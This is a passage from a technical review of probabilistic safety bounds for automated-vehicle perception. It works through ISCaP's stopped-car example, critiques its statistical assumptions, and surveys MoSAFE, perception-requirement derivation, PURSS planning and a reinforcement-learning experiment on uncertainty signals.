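One missed frame rarely matters, because the detector processes another a fraction of a second later. ISCaP therefore uses hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern consists of a scenario in which a wrong action by the car leads to a crash, and the sequences of misperceptions that would cause that action. In one example, the car is waiting to turn left and misses an oncoming vehicle for long enough to start the turn. ISCaP does not count a missed distant parked car in the same scene, because that error is harmless.

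The template divides driving into states, which are snapshots taken at the detector's frame rate. For each pattern, it limits the probability that a given state is a crash:

crash probability per state = crash rate × misperception rate × exposure

- **Exposure** is the probability that a state is the end of such a scenario.
- The **misperception rate** is the probability that the dangerous sequence of errors occurs during the scenario.
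- The **crash rate** is the probability that the scenario ends in a crash if that sequence occurs.

Of the three, the misperception rate depends most on the detector. It also varies with "perception-only conditions", such as the colour of the vehicle ahead, which make errors more likely without changing how the car should drive. A checklist such as CV-HAZOP can supply these conditions. The team estimates a misperception rate for each condition, multiplies it by the share of scenarios in which the condition holds, and adds up the results. A "nominal" group contains all scenarios in which none of the listed conditions holds.

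Salay and colleagues define the patterns so that they do not overlap, which lets a team add their bounds and treat the total as a risk budget. The total also includes a residual term for scenarios that nobody has analysed. Salay and colleagues suggest basing this term on a list of pre-crash scenarios from NHTSA that accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves 0.6% of crashes uncovered. This assumes that automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers. That is doubtful, because automated cars can make errors that human drivers are unlikely to make, such as mistaking the moon for a traffic light.

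### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues work through one pattern in full. The detector is PointPillars, a neural network that finds objects in lidar scans, and the data come from the KITTI dataset, recorded in clear summer daylight around Karlsruhe. The car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h and processes ten frames a second.

1. **Normal approach.** The car starts to brake gently about 35 m away, at 2.01 m/s², and stops 4 m short of the vehicle. This takes about 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames.
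2. **Shortest dangerous interruption.** If the car loses the stopped vehicle, it stops braking and may accelerate. The worst moment is 19.65 m away, when the car has slowed to about 8 m/s. After accelerating for 0.48 seconds it has about 15.5 m left, roughly what it needs to stop at its maximum braking of 2.86 m/s². The interruption lasts five frames.
3. **Tracking.** The tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, drops a vehicle only after nine consecutive misses. A crash therefore requires at least 9 + 5 = 14 missed frames.
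4. **Frame test.** The researchers count how often the detector misses the car ahead, separately for crowded scenes (more than ten objects within 40 m) and all others. They use the upper end of a 99% confidence interval for each miss rate p.
5. **From frames to approaches.** If misses are independent, the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames is Σ C(55, k)·pᵏ·(1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to 55.

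| | Nominal | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper limit for p | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Probability of at least 14 misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper limit for the share of approaches | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution to the misperception rate | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The two contributions add up to a misperception rate of 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one dangerous approach in 10,000. For exposure, the researchers assume a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 m. The car covers 1.11 m per frame, so exposure is 1.11/500 = 0.0022. They set the crash rate to 1, which is cautious because some sequences with 14 misses are harmless. The bound is

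1 × 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.0022 = 2.20 × 10⁻⁷ per state

This is an upper limit of about one crash per 5,000 km for a single scenario, calculated in 2021 to demonstrate the method. That rate would be terrible for a real car, but it is not an estimate of how often current automated cars crash.

### What 67 frames do to the bound

Crowded scenes account for 89% of the misperception rate, although they make up at most 4.3% of approaches and the detector did slightly better in them. The main reason is the small sample of 67 crowded frames, which leaves a wide confidence interval. The calculation for 14 misses then greatly magnifies the difference between 0.067 and 0.110.

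If they had tested 1,479 crowded frames and found the same miss rate of 0.045, the upper limit would be 0.059, and the bound would fall to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, or one crash per 45,000 km. The calculation quantifies a gap in coverage (F2), so a team can see how much it would gain by collecting more crowded scenes.

The published limit of 0.110 is also too low. Salay and colleagues approximate the binomial distribution by a normal curve, which works poorly for three misses in 67 frames. The exact upper limit at the same confidence level is the value of p that satisfies

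Σ C(67, k)·pᵏ·(1 − p)⁶⁷⁻ᵏ = 0.005, summed from k = 0 to 3

The solution is p = 0.154. This raises the probability of 14 misses in a crowded approach from 0.2% to 3.6% and the crash bound about 16-fold, to 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ per state, or one crash per 320 km. If several of the 67 frames show the same car, the limit should be even higher.

### When misses come together

The binomial formula also treats the 55 frames of one approach as independent. Salay and colleagues consider this appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones, where one miss probably means the detector will miss the car in every later frame.

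In the extreme case, either all frames of an approach fail or none do. The misperception rate then equals the frame miss rate, 0.973 × 0.067 + 0.043 × 0.110 = 0.070. This is about 700 times the published value and would mean a crash every 7 km.

The true rate is presumably well below that, but the published calculation gives little idea of its value. If misses were independent, 14 in a row would occur in about one approach in 10¹⁵, even at a miss rate of 0.067. The published figure is much higher because it also counts scattered misses, which the tracker would bridge, so it is far too high for independent misses. But a real crash of this kind would almost certainly involve correlated misses, for which the figure may be far too low.

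Very few unusual vehicles are enough to change the result. Suppose one stopped vehicle in 1,000 is an odd trailer that the detector never detects. The misperception rate rises from about 0.0001 to 0.0011, which means a crash roughly every 450 km. The frame test would almost certainly not reveal these trailers, because they would raise the miss rate by only 0.1 percentage points, while the confidence interval for nominal scenes extends 1.5 points either way.

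The alternative is to test whole approaches and count those with at least 14 misses. This doesn't require assuming that misses within an approach are independent, but it takes many tests. By the zero-failure bound, a team would need about 30,000 different approaches, none with 14 or more misses, to support a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence.

### Error sequences and their severity

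*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) extends this idea from perception to other parts of a driving system. STEAM, the SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model, adds error sequences to the cause-and-effect model of ISO 21448, because the danger of an error often depends on when it occurs and how long it lasts. In MoSAFE, the accompanying method of analysis, engineers start with a dangerous behaviour of the car, such as an interruption in braking, and work backwards through the planner and tracker to find the detector errors that could cause it. They stop at the neural network, whose internal logic they cannot analyse in this way, and estimate from tests how often it produces those errors.

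Duration also affects how bad a crash can be. In one example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 54 km/h. Interruptions totalling less than 1.97 seconds never cause a collision, while those totalling more than 3.57 seconds can cause one in the highest severity class. A team can therefore set a stricter limit for long error sequences than for short ones.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima also checked the stopped-car case in a detailed simulator with a complete driving system. Their model predicted that up to 16 missed frames would be safe once the tracker had picked up the stopped vehicle. They then removed the vehicle from the detector's output for consecutive frames at the worst moment and repeated each test 100 times. No runs with 23 missed frames ended in a collision, but 17% did with 24 and all did with 27. The model was too cautious mainly because it assumed full acceleration while the vehicle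 was lost. They conclude that a team can bound the crash risk by limiting how often 24 or more misses occur within 56 frames.

With this threshold and the ISCaP miss rates of 0.067 and 0.110, the misperception rate depends heavily on whether misses are independent. If they are, it falls from 10⁻⁴ to about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. If all frames fail together, it stays at 0.07. A better braking model can therefore make the bound look excellent without any new evidence about the detector.

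MoSAFE also requires that engineers can interpret the signals between components, such as a distance to an object. Czarnecki and Kuwajima say that this backward reasoning does not work for systems made up mainly of neural networks that pass learned numbers to each other.

### Which influence factors the bound includes

The stopped-car calculation covers some of the seven factors and leaves others to its assumptions:

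| Factor | What the calculation includes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| F1 Conceptual uncertainty | Nothing | It is clear what counts as a car ahead and as a correct detection. |
| F2 Development coverage | Wider confidence intervals for conditions with few frames | The nominal group hides no subgroup with a much higher miss rate. |
| F3 Scene uncertainty | A separate miss rate for crowded scenes | No other scene condition needs its own rate. |
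| F4 Sensor properties | The effect of KITTI's lidar on the measured miss rate | The car's lidar is equally good and works as designed. |
| F5 Labelling uncertainty | Nothing | The labels are correct. |
| F6 Model uncertainty | The measured miss rate | Misses are independent, and the position and speed of a detected car are correct. |
| F7 Operational domain uncertainty | Nothing | The frames represent the roads where the car drives. |

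Small violations of these assumptions can change the bound substantially. Suppose labellers overlooked 15 cars in the nominal frames, about 1% of the total, and the detector missed all of them. The upper limit for the nominal miss rate would rise from 0.067 to 0.078. This would increase the nominal contribution fivefold and the whole bound by almost half. If a domain mismatch raised the nominal miss rate on the road to 0.10, the bound would be about nine times too low.

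A team can add some of its recorded gaps to the calculation as extra conditions. For example, the daylight detector's miss rate for wheelchair users could be as high as 4.9%. Suppose one in 500 pedestrians in the car's path uses a wheelchair (an invented figure), and that when the detector misses a wheelchair user, it misses them in every frame. This group then contributes up to 0.002 × 0.049, or about 10⁻⁴, to the misperception rate, which is as much as the total for stopped cars in the case study.

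### From a risk target to perception requirements

The same kind of calculation can start with an acceptable crash risk and derive requirements for perception, but ISO 21448 gives little guidance on this. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) criticises the standard's quantitative approach and aims for a well-defined way to break down risk. According to *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the 2023 paper argues that the standard misuses conditional probabilities but does not show how to obtain the probabilities.

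Yu and colleagues try to supply the numbers for highway driving. They start with a limit of 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, based on US accident rates. They assign all this risk to perception, arguing that developers can verify planning and actuation thoroughly in simulation.

For position errors, they simulate a car at 130 km/h behind another at 80 km/h. The front car brakes as hard as it can, and the rear car reacts after 0.75 seconds. If the rear car overestimates the gap, it hits the front car, and the speed difference at impact grows with the error. They accept a difference of up to 50 km/h, which allows a position error of 17 m at a distance of about 110 m. From this they derive a limit of about 10 km/h for speed errors.

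The 17 m limit is lax because it allows a serious collision. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example, any impact above 10.3 m/s (37 km/h) can fall into the highest severity class, although their classification is deliberately cautious. The 5 cm requirement in Czarnecki's slides is much stricter, partly because it is meant to prevent collisions altogether.

Yu and colleagues multiply the probability of missing a vehicle by the probability that the traffic situation makes the miss dangerous. They take the second probability from recorded highway traffic for each distance range. The permitted rate of one-second misses is 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ per hour at 25 to 50 m and 1.56 × 10⁻³ per hour at 175 to 200 m. By the zero-failure bound, a team would need about 511,000 hours of driving without such a miss to support the 25 to 50 m limit.

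They then divide this requirement between a camera detector and a lidar detector that feed the same tracker. They do this with Shapley values, a game-theory measure of each participant's average contribution across all possible combinations. To estimate these values, they varied the quality of the detections on KITTI recordings and measured the effect on the tracker's output. Misses by the lidar detector affected the tracker's miss rate about eight times as strongly as misses by the camera detector.

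The final check does not show that the requirement is met. Yu and colleagues report a miss rate of 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ and consider it sufficient, but this is about 24 times the limit of 5.87 × 10⁻⁶. The units also differ, since the miss rate is a share of frames and the limit is a rate per hour. Their published counts, 89 missed frames in 1,000 runs of 5,793 frames, give 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, still above the limit. The method helps show which distances and components matter most, but its numbers are not ready to be used as requirements.

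### Letting the planner absorb uncertainty

If a team cannot show that the detector is reliable enough, the planner can compensate for some of the remaining uncertainty. *PURSS* permits only actions that are safe in every credible state. Czarnecki explains that it represents an uncertain distance or speed as an interval. The planner then applies the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety to the least favourable values.

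The rule for following distance is

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2b)

where v is the car's speed, u the speed of the vehicle ahead, ρ the reaction time, a the acceleration during that time and b the braking rate, here the same for both vehicles. With the values that Yu and colleagues use (0.75 s, 3 m/s² and 6 m/s²) and both vehicles at 80 km/h, the safe distance is 26 m. If perception cannot tell whether the object ahead is moving, the planner has to assume u = 0, and the safe distance becomes 67 m. If the object's distance is also uncertain, say 70 m give or take 5 m, the planner must assume 65 m and brake.

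This protects the car only if the true state is among the credible ones. If the detector confidently reports an empty lane in every frame, nothing prompts the planner to slow down, so PURSS does not solve the problem of the odd trailer. PURSS also makes the car more hesitant, and Czarnecki notes that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety already makes cars drive more conservatively than people do, for example when merging.

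Later work proposes less rigid rules. Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, choose a safety distance such that the probability of needing a larger one stays below a set threshold. Zhang (2024), in *Dependable Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles Considering Perception Uncertainties*, estimates how uncertain a pedestrian's position is and uses that estimate to choose a manoeuvre, such as lowering the maximum speed or leaving a larger buffer around obstacles. Zhang reports better safety in simulations where pedestrians behave unexpectedly.

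### Does a driving agent benefit from knowing?

A planner can also learn how to respond to uncertainty. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues, 2025) tested this with reinforcement learning in the CARLA simulator. The agent had to drive 150 m along a straight road as fast as possible, behind two vehicles that braked periodically. It could accelerate and brake but not steer, and its input was a simplified map of the road from above.

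The researchers simulated misperceptions by removing vehicles from this map. They trained one agent with a correct map, one with vehicles sometimes missing, and one that also received a signal stating exactly which vehicles were missing. They then tested each agent in 60 episodes in which correct and incorrect maps alternated at random:

| | Trained on correct maps | Trained on faulty maps, not informed | Trained on faulty maps, informed |
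|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes completed | 0% | 58% | 33% |
| Average distance travelled | 53 m | 133 m | 116 m |
| Share of actions that were braking | 22% | 70% | 57% |
| Average distance to the vehicle ahead | 23 m | 38 m | 29 m |

Training on faulty maps clearly helped, because it made the agent drive more defensively. The benefit of the signal is much less clear. Grabowsky and colleagues conclude that the informed agent adapts to the situation and generally finishes faster while accounting for risks. It was about a third faster than the uninformed agent in this test, but it completed fewer episodes in all five test conditions, including the one with a correct map.

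The reward is a likely reason. The agent earned points for speed and lost 50 points for either a collision or running out of time. It therefore had no special incentive to avoid crashes and may have used the signal to drive faster when that increased its expected reward. A higher collision penalty might have produced a different result.

The experiment is weak evidence about real cars because the task was simple and the signal was always correct, unlike any real uncertainty estimate. It does show that accurate uncertainty information will not necessarily make a learned planner safer. Under PURSS, the planner cannot use that information to drive faster instead of more safely, because fixed rules determine which actions are allowed.
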